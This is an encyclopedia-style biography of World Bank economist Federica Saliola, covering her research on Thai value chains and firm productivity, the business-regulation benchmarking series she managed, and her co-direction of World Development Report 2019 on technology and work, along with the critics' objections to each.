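# Federica Saliola: World Bank economist and co-director of World Development Report 2019

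## Education, research on firms and first World Bank posts, to 2013

Federica Saliola is an economist who has spent most of her career at the World Bank, working on firms, business regulation and jobs. Her best-known work is World Development Report 2019, on how technology changes work, which she directed with the economist Simeon Djankov.

The World Bank is an international institution, owned by its member governments, that lends money to poorer countries and advises them on policy. Its economists also do a great deal of research. They run surveys, build datasets, write working papers under their own names, and produce large reports that often carry only the Bank's name. RePEc's *Federica Saliola*, a bibliography of her work, lists both papers and reports, which need to be read differently. Working papers carry a standard notice that the findings belong to the authors and do not necessarily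 represent the Bank's views. The Bank issues them to get results out quickly, even if they are not fully polished. A report that lists "World Bank" as its author is an institutional product, whoever led it.

### Degrees

Saliola holds a Laurea (the traditional Italian university degree) in Political Science from La Sapienza in Rome and a PhD in Economics. Biographies of her differ on where she took the doctorate. The current version of the World Bank's profile, *Federica Saliola*, and World Economics' author page, *Dr Federica Saliola*, give the University of Rome III, a separate university. An older version of the World Bank profile and the Economic Research Forum's biography, *Federica Saliola*, list the doctorate, then the Laurea, and then La Sapienza as the only university, which could apply to both degrees or only to the Laurea.

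Rome III is the better-supported reading. Two biographies state it outright, and the shorter sentence is compatible with it. It also has some indirect support, because a research centre at Rome III issued the first version (Pietrobelli and Saliola, 2007) of her earliest journal article, *Power Relationships along the Value Chain*.

### Buyers and suppliers in Thailand

Her first two journal articles are about global value chains, in which firms in several countries each add part of a final product. Economists had long asked whether a poor country's firms learn from trade and from foreign investors, but they mostly looked at how much the country exports or how much foreign capital comes in. Value-chain researchers study governance, meaning who sets the terms of production and how closely the buyer gets involved in the supplier's work. Trade statistics could look the same whether a buyer just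 places an order and pays the invoice or also sends drawings, inspects quality and helps redesign the production line.

In *Power relationships along the value chain*, Pietrobelli and Saliola (2008) used a new dataset on firms in Thailand to measure value chain governance by the levels and types of buyers' involvement with their suppliers. This involvement could concern a product's characteristics, design and quality, or extend to spreading technology and doing joint research and development. The two then estimated how the measure related to suppliers' productivity.

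More intense involvement generally went with higher supplier productivity. Chains led by multinational corporations also had more kinds of contact, and usually more intense contact, than purely domestic chains. Yet the link between governance and productivity was stronger in the domestic chains, where involvement was weaker, than among exporters or firms supplying multinationals. Pietrobelli and Saliola suggested that different knowledge passes along the two kinds of chain, and that the gap in capabilities between leader and supplier is larger in the domestic ones. Selection might also produce the pattern, since the buyer has less to improve if a firm must already be good to win a multinational's contract.

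Saliola and Zanfei (2009), in *Multinational firms, global value chains and the organization of knowledge transfer*, turned the question around. Here the relationship is the thing to explain. Their data covered 1,385 firms active in Thailand in 2001–2003. (The Foundation of Thailand Productivity Institute ran a manufacturing survey with the Bank's help in 2004, as Thailand Productivity Institute's *Manufacturing Sector Survey Questionnaire* (2004) shows, and the data may well come from it.) The method was a multinomial logit, a standard model for outcomes that fall into several categories with no natural order. It gives firm *i* a probability of being in category *j*:

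P(*i* in *j*) = exp(*x*ᵢ·*β*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*x*ᵢ·*β*ₖ)

The list *x*ᵢ contains the characteristics of the firm and of the multinationals around it, and each category has its own coefficients *β*. One category is the baseline, with its coefficients set to zero. A positive coefficient for another category means that the characteristic raises the odds of that category relative to the baseline.

The most important relationships were the knowledge-intensive ones, in which substantial technical and organisational know-how moves along the chain. These were more likely where global buyers were present in the local market, where multinationals tried to adapt their technology to local conditions, and where the Thai firms had stronger technical capabilities. By contrast, older subsidiaries and those that bought a larger share of their inputs locally, though also more locally rooted, tended to have relationships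 with a lower technological profile. This finding is awkward for a government that presses foreign investors to buy local, since local purchasing alone does not seem to bring much knowledge.

If technically capable firms are the ones that get knowledge-intensive relationships, as Saliola and Zanfei found, then part of the 2008 correlation may arise because better suppliers attract more attention from buyers, though neither article's estimates show how much.

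Other work has complicated the idea that closer involvement is simply better. *The sustainability of global chain governance*, another study of Thai manufacturers, used a statistical technique to group firms by their pattern of answers. Supplying a multinational helped firms improve their processes and make minor product improvements. However, firms were less likely to develop their own brands in chains that the buyer dominated, and more likely to in cooperative networks. A supplier can therefore become more productive without becoming more independent, and the 2008 article measured productivity. In *The influence of value chain governance on innovation performance*, Brancati, Pietrobelli and Torres Mazzi (2024) found that suppliers in Italy innovated less when buyers dealt with them at arm's length, especially if the suppliers were less capable. That fits the Thai result, though their findings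 also partly contradict the common view that close, relational chains are best for learning.

### First posts at the Bank

Saliola came to the Bank as a consultant. World Economics lists one assignment with the Development Economics Research Group, the Bank's in-house research department, and another with the Bank's Middle East and North Africa region. She then became Program Coordinator of the Enterprise Analysis Unit, which runs the Bank's enterprise surveys. None of these posts has a published date but, judging by the order of her career, she held them before 2013, when she became a manager in the Global Indicators Group.

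The move suited her research. An enterprise survey asks a sample of firms about sales, costs, workers and obstacles to doing business, which is similar to the material she had used on Thailand. Since 2006 the unit has followed a common method, so that firms in Peru and Ethiopia, for example, answer comparable questions. *Measuring Total Factor Productivity Using the Enterprise Surveys* (Francis, Karalashvili and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 the unit had conducted more than 168,000 face-to-face interviews with managers and owners in 144 economies.

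### From a questionnaire to a productivity estimate

Saliola's main work with these surveys was on total factor productivity, the output a firm gets beyond what its measured labour, capital and materials explain. She and Murat Şeker, an economist in the same unit, published a short note in 2011 and a journal article, *A cross-country analysis of total factor productivity using micro-level data*, in 2018. The article covers 69 developing countries. Research of this kind had been scarce because no one had comparable firm data for so many poor countries.

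No manager can report total factor productivity directly, so the economist has to back it out of other answers. Şeker laid out the steps in a talk, Şeker (2011), in *Total Factor Productivity Analysis Across the Developing World*. The survey supplies four figures for each manufacturer: annual sales (*Y*), the cost of buying all its machinery, vehicles and equipment again (*K*), its annual wage bill (*L*), and its spending on raw materials and intermediate goods (*M*). Şeker converted everything into dollars at constant prices and threw out extreme values. He then assumed that output follows a Cobb-Douglas production function, the standard textbook form:

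*Y* = *A* · *K*^α · *L*^β · *M*^γ

After taking logarithms, this becomes a straight-line equation that a regression can fit for each country, with an allowance for industry. The exponents are elasticities: with β at 0.46, one percent more labour goes with 0.46 percent more output. Whatever the inputs fail to explain is log *A*, the productivity term:

log *A* = log *Y* − α log *K* − β log *L* − γ log *M*

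Şeker's average elasticities across countries were 0.10 for capital, 0.46 for labour and 0.54 for materials. The following example applies them to two invented firms with invented dollar figures.

| | Firm A | Firm B | B as a multiple of A | Output multiple this predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2.00 | 2.00^0.10 = 1.07 |
| Labour | 200,000 | 250,000 | 1.25 | 1.25^0.46 = 1.11 |
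| Materials | 500,000 | 700,000 | 1.40 | 1.40^0.54 = 1.20 |
| Sales | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 1.50 | |

Firm B sells 50 percent more than Firm A, but it also uses more of every input. The extra inputs alone would make its expected sales about 42 percent higher (1.07 × 1.11 × 1.20). Dividing 1.50 by 1.42 gives roughly 1.05, so Firm B is about 5 percent more productive.

There are two ways to calculate a country's productivity from that of its firms. The simple average treats every firm alike, while the aggregate weights each firm by its share of sales, so large firms count for more. If the two invented firms made up a whole country and Firm A's log productivity were zero, Firm B's would be about 0.052, the simple average would be 0.026, and the aggregate would be 0.031. The aggregate is higher because the larger firm is also more productive.

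In Şeker's comparison of 13 countries, Turkey ranked second on aggregate productivity, behind Indonesia, but only eighth on the simple average. In a note in Turkish, *Dünya Bankası İşletme Anketlerinde Toplam Faktör Verimliliği*, Şeker (2012) interprets this as a sign that Turkey's large firms outperform its small ones by more than is usual elsewhere. The ranking on the simple average deserves some caution because ten of the other twelve countries were within 1.5 percent of Turkey.

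*Total factor productivity across the developing world* (2011), an earlier note Saliola co-wrote, ranked 80 developing countries within their regions by the productivity of their manufacturers. Hungary, Peru, Ethiopia and Indonesia had the highest aggregate productivity in their regions. On simple averages, Moldova and Nicaragua replaced Hungary and Peru. The note also presented estimates for single industries as the most useful for policymakers, because they show where a country has an advantage. Brazil, for example, had the highest average productivity in both garments and chemicals.

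Small samples and missing answers may make such rankings less reliable. In his talk the same year, Şeker left Hungary out of the comparison because it had only 74 usable firms and too many of them were large. Of the 30,274 manufacturers in the surveys, 21,412 gave enough information for a productivity estimate, and larger firms were often better represented among them. In Indonesia, large firms made up 2.6 percent of the population but 21.3 percent of the productivity sample. However, Şeker found that applying survey weights made little difference to average productivity, except in Brazil.

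The choice of formula matters more. Şeker tried six versions. Adding energy as an input barely changed the order of countries (a rank correlation of 0.92 with the basic version), but using a more flexible function, the translog, lowered the correlation to 0.57. Mexico had the lowest aggregate productivity of the 13 countries under the basic formula but ranked in the middle under the translog.

Francis and colleagues, working in the same unit nine years later, preferred the translog, which lets the effect of one input depend on how much of the others the firm uses. In their tests, it fitted the sales data better in all 16 industry groups. They also estimated each industry separately, pooling countries, whereas Şeker's main estimates used the same elasticities for all industries in a country. Francis and colleagues call that sort of assumption "almost surely too restrictive".

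Two of their other caveats apply to any estimate from these surveys, including their own. A manager who knows the firm is efficient may buy more inputs as a result, which distorts the elasticities. The surveys also record revenue rather than physical output, so if Firm B in the example charges 5 percent more because it has no local competitor, the method will count the higher price as higher productivity.

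In their 2018 article, Seker and Saliola used the common survey method to compare average productivity across types of firm and business conditions, including exporting, innovation, foreign ownership, access to finance and regulation. They intended the comparisons as a basis for testing what economists believe about productivity in developing countries. Such comparisons can show, for example, that exporters are more productive than other firms, but not whether exporting made them so.

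### Europe and Turkey

Saliola also worked on productivity in richer countries. She wrote "Productivity growth in Europe", a 2013 World Bank working paper, with Andrea Dall'Olio, Mariana Iootty and Naoto Kanehira. The same four economists followed it in 2014 with "Enterprise productivity: a three-speed Europe", a European Central Bank working paper.

The World Bank names Saliola as a contributor to several of its larger reports from these years: *Golden Growth*, on the European economic model; the *Turkey Investment Climate Assessment*, on that country's recovery from crisis through private-sector growth; a report on women's entrepreneurship in the Middle East and North Africa; and a study of how private firms create jobs and reduce poverty. Her part in them is harder to determine because a contributor's credit is less specific than a byline, and their arguments are the Bank's. She continued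 to use firm data in her own research after she left the survey unit, including in later papers on public procurement.

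## Managing comparisons of business regulation, 2013 to 2017

From 2013 to 2017 Saliola was a manager in the Global Indicators Group, the World Bank unit that produced cross-country measures of business regulation. Her earlier work had used firms' reports of their own sales and costs. The group mostly asked lawyers, officials and other local experts what the rules were and how long procedures took, then turned the answers into scores. Doing Business, the Bank's best-known comparison of business rules, already used this method. Saliola's job was to develop similar programmes for particular fields, including agribusiness, skills, information technology, public procurement (what governments buy from private firms) and public-private partnerships (PPPs), in which a company finances, builds or runs public infrastructure under a long contract.

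The World Bank counts nine global reports published under her leadership, three in each of three series. Her role varied, according to the reports' acknowledgments. She led the team for the World Bank's *Benchmarking Public Procurement 2016* and *Benchmarking Public Procurement 2017* (2016), both under the general direction of Augusto Lopez-Claros, who headed the group. Tania Ghossein led the team for the Bank's *Benchmarking Public-Private Partnerships Procurement 2017* (2016), and Saliola shared the general direction with Lopez-Claros. Saliola was Program Manager for the agriculture work, and her group produced the 2016 agriculture report jointly with the Bank's agriculture department. All nine are institutional reports, although the Bank's catalogue credits the 2017 procurement report to Saliola, Ghossein and Lopez Claros (2016) by name.

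### The three series

*Enabling the Business of Agriculture* compares the rules facing companies that serve farmers, such as seed producers, tractor importers, lenders and hauliers. The project began with a request from a G8 meeting in 2012, according to Itad's *External Review of Enabling the Business of Agriculture* (2018), an evaluation that Britain's aid department commissioned. The pilot covered 10 countries, the 2016 edition 40 and the 2017 edition 62. The 2016 edition's main finding was that countries where agriculture makes up less than a quarter of GDP had better rules on average, according to the World Bank's *Agribusiness Rules Lag in Agriculture Dependent Countries* (2016). These countries also tend to be richer, so income may explain the gap as much as farming does.

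*Benchmarking Public Procurement* follows a firm that wants to sell to the government, from finding the tender to getting paid or filing a complaint. It began as a pilot in 10 economies and expanded to 77 and then 180. In the 2017 edition, the World Bank found that suppliers received timely payment in only a third of economies. In seven economies, including Gabon and Iraq, they waited more than six months. Richer governments generally paid faster but were no quicker to settle complaints. In Luxembourg, a decision could take 360 days.

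The third series, *Procuring Infrastructure PPPs*, started as *Benchmarking PPP Procurement*. The World Bank's *Room for Improvement in How Governments Prepare, Procure and Manage Public-Private Partnerships* (2016) lists the series' four subjects as preparing a project, choosing the private partner, handling unsolicited proposals from companies, and managing the contract. The series covered 10 economies in its 2015 pilot, then 82, and then 135 in the World Bank's *Procuring Infrastructure Public-Private Partnerships Report 2018* (2018). Many economies scored poorly on preparation and contract management.

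### How a seed law becomes a score

The indicator for registering a new seed variety illustrates the method. In many countries a company cannot sell a new variety until the government has tested and approved it. Slow approval delays farmers' access to better seed, but farmers may end up with bad seed if the government doesn't require approval.

The agriculture team sent questionnaires to local experts in each country. Every questionnaire described a standard business case, so that experts in Kenya and Denmark would have the same situation in mind. For seed, the case was a private company registering a new maize variety, from application to final release.

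The answers form two kinds of indicators, according to Agrilinks, a site for agricultural development workers. Legal indicators compare a country's rules with a list of good practices. These include accepting test results from foreign authorities, keeping an up-to-date catalogue online, and having a committee to approve new varieties that meets regularly and has members from outside the government. Efficiency indicators record the number of procedures, the days they take and their cost as a percentage of income per person.

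The World Bank's *EBA Measuring Seed Sector Performance* (2016) describes the checks that followed: a first validation by experts in the Bank's country offices, several rounds with governments, and then peer review of the report.

The team then converted the results to a scale from 0 to 100. Yes-or-no rules are easy to convert because a country either follows the good practice or does not. Days and costs need a yardstick, and the agriculture reports used "distance to frontier", which places each country between the worst and the best performer. In its simplest form the calculation is:

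score = 100 × (worst − country) / (worst − best)

In the World Bank's *Enabling the Business of Agriculture 2016*, registering a fertilizer took between 15 and 1,125 days. Under this formula, a country that took 570 days would be halfway between the two and score 50. If the slowest country had taken 600 days instead, the same 570 days would score about 5. Extreme cases can therefore change other countries' scores unless the team caps them.

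Bangladesh scored 70.8 for seed in 2016, a figure that combined one score for registration with another for seed development and certification. The country did better on markets (80.4) and much worse on fertilizer (52.8) and machinery (38.1). A minister using these scores to plan reforms would address tractors before seed.

The World Bank's *Enabling the Business of Agriculture 2017* ranked the Netherlands, Spain, Denmark, Italy and Poland highest for seed regulation, and Cameroon, Laos, Rwanda, Haiti and Liberia lowest. The details for Nicaragua and Niger show problems that a combined score would not. Nicaragua followed most of the good practices for registration, and its committee met every month, yet registering a seed variety took 650 days and cost 787 percent of income per person. Niger had a strong law, a committee that included all the interested parties and an online catalogue, but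 no private company was registering maize there.

### Do better rules go with better results?

In *Regulatory constraints to agricultural productivity*, Divanbeigi and Saliola (2017) also used these data to build one measure of the quality of farm regulation and another of its efficiency, and compared both with agricultural performance across countries. Productivity was higher on average where rules imposed lower transaction costs and where countries followed more good practices. The relationship was stronger where low transaction costs and good practices occurred together, as the Nicaraguan case would suggest.

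The data cover many countries at a single point in time, so they cannot show that productivity rises after a reform. Countries with capable governments may have both better seed laws and better roads, schools and irrigation.

A second paper has more detail. It was Saliola's first published work with Simeon Djankov, although the two had written an unpublished note on the size of procurement with Asif Islam the year before. The approach owed a good deal to Djankov, who had helped devise the method of comparing regulation through a standard hypothetical case in 2002. Djankov, Ghossein and colleagues (2017), in *Public Procurement Regulation and Road Quality*, looked at 142 economies in 2016. More than 1,900 experts answered questions about a local authority that plans to resurface a flat two-lane road. (The paper describes the bidder as a firm that has won similar contracts, whereas the procurement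 report describes it as new to public tenders. The difference could matter, since newcomers may have more paperwork.)

The procurement index averages three scores and runs from 0 to 1. The United States came first with 0.94 overall, scoring 0.98 for bid preparation, 0.83 for bid and contract management and 1.00 for paying suppliers. Sudan came last with 0.27.

For road quality, the four economists used a rating from 1 to 5 that logistics professionals give to a country's trade and transport infrastructure. They called it a crude measure, and a good port could presumably raise it as well as a good road. They then estimated how far the rating rises with the index, holding other things constant:

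| Economies and factors held constant | Coefficient on the index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 142: income per person, region | 1.21 | 0.32 |
| All 142: the same, plus rule of law | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| All 142: the same, plus rainfall and urban population | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 130 with data: the same, plus government consumption | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Outside the OECD: factors as in the third row | 1.11 | 0.32 |
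| OECD members: factors as in the third row | −0.18 | 0.76 |

With a coefficient of 0.94, the difference between Sudan's index and that of the United States is associated with a difference of about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale. Djankov and his co-authors warned against reading much into the exact size, because both measures only rank countries.

They suggested several reasons why procurement rules might matter. If more firms can find and understand a tender, a better firm is more likely to win, a local cartel is harder to maintain, and officials have less room to favour a friend. They cited a study of India in which electronic procurement improved road quality, mainly by bringing in better contractors.

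The table also gives only weak support for a contrast between rich and poor countries. The estimate for the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, is very imprecise, with a rough 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.3 that includes the estimate for the other countries. The paper's abstract emphasises the result outside the OECD, and its text suggests that countries with weaker institutions need procurement safeguards more, which may still be right.

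Individual countries fit the pattern loosely. Haiti had the lowest infrastructure rating in the sample but scored higher than the United Kingdom on procurement (0.60 against 0.58). Germany had the highest infrastructure rating but scored just below Sierra Leone on procurement. A government can fail to follow good rules, or build good roads under rules that experts score as mediocre.

In the abstract, Djankov and colleagues also wrote that improving procurement "improves road quality", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In the text, they told readers to treat the findings as correlations, since the data cover one year and some unmeasured factor might explain both good rules and good roads.

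Djankov returned to the question with other co-authors, including Bosio. They found that better procurement practice correlated with better outcomes across countries, but that procurement laws did not. Stricter laws correlated with better outcomes only where the public sector had little capacity. They argued that capable officials need some discretion to turn away poor bidders. This supports the 2017 paper's idea about weak institutions more than its overall result.

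The third paper, *Public Procurement and the Private Business Sector* (Ghossein, Islam and Saliola, 2018), combined the study of procurement rules with firm-level data. According to Taş and Hoekman (2020), it covered 59,000 firms in 109 economies and confirmed an earlier finding from 88 countries that firms are more likely to take part in public procurement where the system is more transparent and relies more on open competition. This is evidence for the first step in the road-quality argument, that open rules bring in more bidders. But firms in the same country face largely the same rules, so the effective comparison is between 109 economies, not 59,000 firms, and those economies differ in many other ways.

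### The objection from farm and land-rights groups

The agriculture series met organised opposition from the start. Our Land Our Business, a campaign that Common Dreams (2015) described as more than 260 NGOs, farmer groups and trade unions, asked the Bank why it had not spoken to farmers before promoting reforms. In January 2017, 157 organisations and academics wrote to the Bank's president and the five donors to demand an immediate end to the project, according to the Oakland Institute's *Civil Society Denounces World Bank’s Scheme to Hijack Farmers’ Rights to Seeds* (2017). The Oakland Institute, an American think tank, was among the leading critics. Its director, Anuradha Mittal, later also objected to a new indicator on land. In *An Open Letter to the World Bank*, she accused the programme of bias towards industrial agriculture and large companies.

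The charge is easiest to assess for seed. Many small farmers save seed from their own harvest or swap it with neighbours. The indicators instead cover the formal system, in which companies breed, register and certify varieties, and a country scores better if it grants breeders intellectual property rights. Depending on its wording, a law granting these rights can limit farmers' freedom to save or sell protected seed. Governments often reform what others measure, so the critics feared that the scores would lead governments to favour the companies.

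In the 2017 report, the World Bank explained that it focused on formal systems because they are more uniform and have international standards, so comparable data exist, whereas informal practice varies even within a country. It described informal seed systems as vital to biodiversity, piloted separate indicators on farmer-managed seed, and promised to cover more of the informal sector later. According to the World Bank's *About Us*, after the 2017 edition it responded to feedback by narrowing the indicators to areas that affect a farmer's day-to-day operations.

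Comparability is a fair reason to leave something out of an index, but it does not address the worry about incentives. Itad made much the same point about the machinery indicators, which covered only tractors. The Bank may have chosen tractors for technical reasons, but some of Itad's interviewees thought simpler equipment mattered more to smallholders. A few Bank officials told the reviewers that critics mainly lacked technical understanding. The critics strongly disagreed, as did many others, including staff at the British aid department. A smaller group of NGOs had been giving the team technical advice, which seems to have improved some indicators, but the group stopped in 2017 after the team ignored many of its proposals.

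There is less evidence on whether the scores helped or hurt small farmers. Itad found the index credible and widely respected, but did not test the indicator method and judged that it could not directly evaluate the effect on small farmers. The effect on reforms was still at an early stage, although the team's products had entered policy discussions in 19 countries.

### What became of the series

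*Enabling the Business of Agriculture* continued after Saliola left. Its 2019 edition covered 101 countries, and the World Bank's *47 Countries Make 67 Reforms to Help Farmers Grow Their Business* (2019) reported reforms made over two years. The 2019 edition seems to have been the last, though the Bank has since offered an agribusiness assessment that also relies on expert surveys and records steps, time and cost. *Benchmarking Public Procurement* seems to have ended as a separate report with its 2017 edition, whose data the Bank also used in Doing Business. The partnership series got its new name in 2018, the year after Saliola left the group.

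## Co-directing World Development Report 2019

Saliola next co-directed the 2019 edition of the World Development Report (WDR), the Bank's most prominent publication. The Bank has published the WDR since 1978, with each edition on a single theme. The 2019 edition, *The Changing Nature of Work*, was about how technology affects jobs and how governments should respond.

Saliola and Djankov led the team together, according to the acknowledgements in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2019* (2019). Other descriptions of her role differ. One World Bank profile calls her Director of the report, while her current one calls her co-Director. Khosla, who interviewed Djankov for the student journal *SAIS Perspectives* in October 2018, introduced him as the director and did not mention her.

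The core team had thirteen other members, some of whom contributed heavily to particular chapters. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2021 Team Members* credits the economist Rong Chen as a principal author who analysed automation and the rise of digital platform firms. Those are two of the subjects people most associate with the report, so its arguments are not all Saliola's or Djankov's own.

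According to Peter Bakvis (2018), writing for Inequality.org, Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, directed the 2019 report until he lost his job in January 2018 after criticising Doing Business. Djankov, who had founded Doing Business, replaced him as director. The 2019 report's acknowledgements still thank Romer for guidance.

Djankov was often the public voice of the project, and he signed the Bank's launch post alone. But he and Saliola also appeared together. The programme for a roundtable near Florence in April 2019, the EUI's *World Bank 2019 World Development Report “The Changing Nature of Work”* (2019), lists both as presenters. (The EUI is the European University Institute, which hosted the event.)

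### Drafting in public

The team was the first to publish a WDR while still writing it, putting the latest draft online every Friday at 5 pm and inviting comments. Djankov and Saliola explained the idea in a joint World Bank blog post, *Divining the future of work* (2018), calling it a "unique collaborative experiment".

The public drafting went on for seven months and brought in thousands of comments. In his World Bank launch post, *The World Development Report 2019, The Changing Nature of Work*, Djankov put the number of downloads at 370,000, a record for a Bank report. Because the drafts were public, critics also attacked passages months before the final version came out.

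### Automation against innovation

The report's central idea is a race between automation and innovation. Employment depends on whether machines replace workers in existing tasks faster than innovation creates products, industries and tasks that need workers.

VoxEU, an economics site, carried a column on the report that describes its diagram of this race. The diagram lines up sectors from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Automation eats into the line at one end while innovation extends it at the other. A simple formula captures the idea:

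jobs = workers per task × (*N* − *A*)

Here *N* is the number of tasks in the economy and *A* is the number that machines do. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100 tasks and machines do 20 of them. Each of the other 80 employs 10,000 people, so there are 800,000 jobs. Machines then take over another 12 tasks.

| Invented case | New tasks created | Change in jobs | Jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
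| Ten years, fast innovation | 15 | +30,000 | 830,000 |
| Ten years, slow innovation | 8 | −40,000 | 760,000 |
| First three years of fast innovation, with all the automation in those years | 4.5 | −75,000 | 725,000 |

In the first case the country gains jobs, but 120,000 people still lose theirs and may not have the skills for the new ones. The third case has the same innovation as the first (1.5 new tasks a year). If automation then stops, the country will still reach 830,000 jobs after ten years, but it goes through a bad slump first, so speed matters as well as the final balance.

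The formula leaves out some factors that the team considered. If machines make a product cheaper, for example, people may buy more of it, and the remaining tasks may need more workers. Firms also have less reason to replace workers where labour is cheap relative to machines.

The model does not predict whether technology will create more jobs than it destroys. The team called forecasts of technology-induced job losses "basically useless", because technology destroys jobs in some sectors and creates them in others. Yet it also judged that fears about jobs and working conditions were "on balance unfounded". That judgment must rest on historical evidence, so it depends on the assumption that new technology will behave like the old.

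### The evidence in 2018

The best-known number in the report comes from research by Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn. According to them, technology that replaces routine work created more than 23 million jobs across Europe from 1999 to 2016. Machines displaced some workers, but overall demand for labour rose. This is useful evidence against the idea that automation must reduce employment, but it covers a rich continent and technology that mostly did routine work.

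The team also found that industry's share of employment had fallen in many rich countries but had stayed at around 10 percent in low-income countries since 1991. In Vietnam it had risen from 9 to 25 percent. Djankov told Khosla that the problem was therefore geographic. New manufacturing jobs were going to East Asia and not, as development economists had expected, moving on to Africa, Latin America or South Asia. He called this the report's "most troubling finding".

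Occupations that rely heavily on non-routine cognitive and social skills had grown since 2001. In advanced economies their share of employment had gone from 33 percent to 41 percent, and in emerging economies, where it started at 19 percent, it had reached 23 percent. The team expected this trend to continue and argued that people should learn to solve complex problems, work in teams and adapt, because these skills would be hard for machines to replicate.

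The team thought the public had an exaggerated idea of the gig economy, in which people take short-term assignments instead of a regular job. According to VoxEU, only 0.4 percent of the labour force in Germany and the Netherlands did such work, and the best global estimate was below 0.5 percent. Freelancers of all kinds numbered about 84 million, less than 3 percent of the world's workers, and many of them also had an ordinary job. However, the data were limited, and a small share at one date does not rule out fast growth.

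Informal employment was a much bigger problem than the predicted loss of jobs to robots, because the typical worker in a poor country had never had a secure job. Around 2 billion people worked without the protection attached to a registered job. In Peru, the informal share had stayed at about 75 percent for 30 years despite growth and reform.

### Schools, a social minimum and taxes

Based on these findings, the team proposed a package of policies it called a new social contract. The package began with human capital, meaning the health, knowledge and skills that make people productive. The report introduced the Bank's Human Capital Index, which covers 157 economies and estimates how productive a child born in 2018 will be as an adult, compared with someone who had full health and a complete education. In the lowest-scoring countries, the index estimated that a child would be between a third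 and half as productive. The team wanted more spending, especially on early childhood, because later learning builds on those years.

The team then turned to social protection. Many countries pay for pensions and sickness insurance through contributions from employers and workers, which leaves out anyone without a formal job. The team proposed a guaranteed social minimum that doesn't depend on employment, with mandatory and voluntary insurance on top. Coverage would expand gradually, starting with the poorest, a principle the team called progressive universalism. The team considered a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but thought it untested and too expensive for emerging economies. Paying every adult enough to close the average poverty gap would cost 9.6 percent of GDP in low-income countries.

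The team then made its most controversial argument, that once people had better protection outside their jobs, governments could loosen labour regulation where appropriate so that workers could move between jobs more easily.

The whole package would cost 6 to 8 percent of GDP. The team suggested funding it through value added tax (VAT), property taxes, carbon taxes, excise taxes on sugar and tobacco, and an end to tax avoidance by multinationals, among other sources. It's hard to see how the poorest countries could raise that much soon. The World Bank estimated that more efficient tax systems could raise 3 to 5 percent of GDP in sub-Saharan African countries, and that property taxes could add about 1 percent in poor countries. Even if the two sources don't overlap, they would raise at most about 6 percent, the bottom of the range.

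Taxing the money hidden in tax havens would not close the gap either. Djankov told Khosla that the profits and gains hidden there amounted to about 6 to 8 percent of global GDP each year, but he may have mixed up two figures, because the report gives that range as the cost of the reforms. Governments lose $100–240 billion a year to tax avoidance by companies, which is well under 1 percent of global GDP.

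### What Saliola signed

In their joint blog post, Saliola and Djankov wrote that technological change was "not happening as rapidly as believed". They also wanted a new social contract, much greater investment in human capital, and more concern about inequality, especially inequality of opportunity.

The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, instead emphasized the speed of change in the World Bank's launch release, *Jobs of the future require more investment in people* (2018): "The nature of work is not only changing – it's changing rapidly." Djankov's interview helps to explain the directors' position. He said that new technology had not yet produced large productivity gains anywhere, and that without unusually fast adoption there was no reason to expect unusually high unemployment.

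An article in the *Journal of International Affairs*, also called "The Changing Nature of Work", is very probably a joint work as well. The journal's directory lists Saliola as an author in that issue, although the legal database vLex names only Djankov. The article follows the report closely. It points out that Germany, South Korea and Singapore had the most robots per worker and still had high employment. It also warns that very large technology firms can use their networks of users to shut out competitors and move profits to low-tax countries.

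### Objections from unions, NGOs and the ILO

The fiercest dispute was over labour law. Bakvis reported that the draft favoured lower minimum wages, easier dismissal and British-style zero-hours contracts, under which an employer hires people without guaranteeing them any work. He contrasted this with the Bank's WDR 2013, which found that labour regulations mostly had little effect on employment.

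The team dropped its support for zero-hours contracts before publication, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank’s vision of work leaves it isolated from the international community* (2018). The Project, an NGO that monitors the Bank, thought the final version was otherwise very similar to the drafts. GlobalMarkets' *World Bank sparks row over ‘too strict’ labour rules* quotes passages that remained, including the finding that countries with "burdensome dismissal procedures" tended to have smaller technology-intensive sectors. Oxfam's *World Bank flagship report downplays inequality* (2018) called it irresponsible to promote "the dismantling of the rights that workers have long fought for".

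Michal Rutkowski, the Bank's senior director for social protection and jobs, gave the Bank's answer at the launch meetings in Bali, rather than either of the report's directors. Edwards (2018) reported in *Civil society slams flagship World Bank report on the future of work* that Rutkowski said the recommendations were mainly about informal workers, whose needs he considered far more serious than those of people with union agreements. He saw nothing in the report that opposed the work of unions, but he thought too much regulation could deepen the divide between protected workers and everyone else.

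The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), which represents 207 million workers, answered part of this well. Its response, also titled *World Development Report 2019* (2018), noted that starting a business had become far cheaper since 2005 in the Bank's own data, yet informality had barely moved. That gives reason to doubt that cutting more red tape would bring workers into formal jobs. The point is stronger against business deregulation than against changes to dismissal rules, which those data don't measure. The 2019 report also conflicts less directly with WDR 2013 than it seems to, because strict rules could leave the total number of jobs about the same and still discourage firms in fast-changing industries, although the 2019 correlation doesn't prove that they do.

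Saliola returned to the subject years later in a discussion paper with Eliana Carranza and Truman Packard. *Making regulation work better for workers*, a World Bank post drawing on that paper, is more favourable to regulation and says it could make labour markets more resilient and inclusive where institutions are strong.

The critics thought the team had worried too little about who would benefit from automation. The Bretton Woods Project's *Pro-business agenda drives World Bank’s report on the future of work* (2018) cited an International Monetary Fund working paper whose model showed workers' share of national income falling substantially unless governments acted vigorously. Kate Lappin of Public Services International, a union federation, told the Bali meetings that technology was lowering the value of labour and giving capital more power. Rutkowski replied that new and more productive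 jobs would more than make up for those lost. Pinelopi Koujianou Goldberg, the Bank's new chief economist, told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that the fear of robots eliminating jobs was "not supported by the evidence so far". That doesn't really answer Lappin, because employment can grow while workers get a smaller share of what they produce.

The team reported that income inequality had fallen or stayed the same in 37 of 41 emerging economies between 2007 and 2015. The ITUC objected that "unchanged" included rises of up to one percentage point, and that the period began with a financial crisis, when the rich often lose heavily. It added that the oil price had dropped by 58 percent, which would have hurt the oligarchs in Russia, the team's main example of falling inequality. These are fair criticisms of a short comparison, but they don't show that inequality was rising in most of the 41 countries,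 because the longer trends the ITUC cited start in the 1980s and include rich economies. Djankov conceded to Khosla that the usual measures miss the wealth that the super-rich hide offshore.

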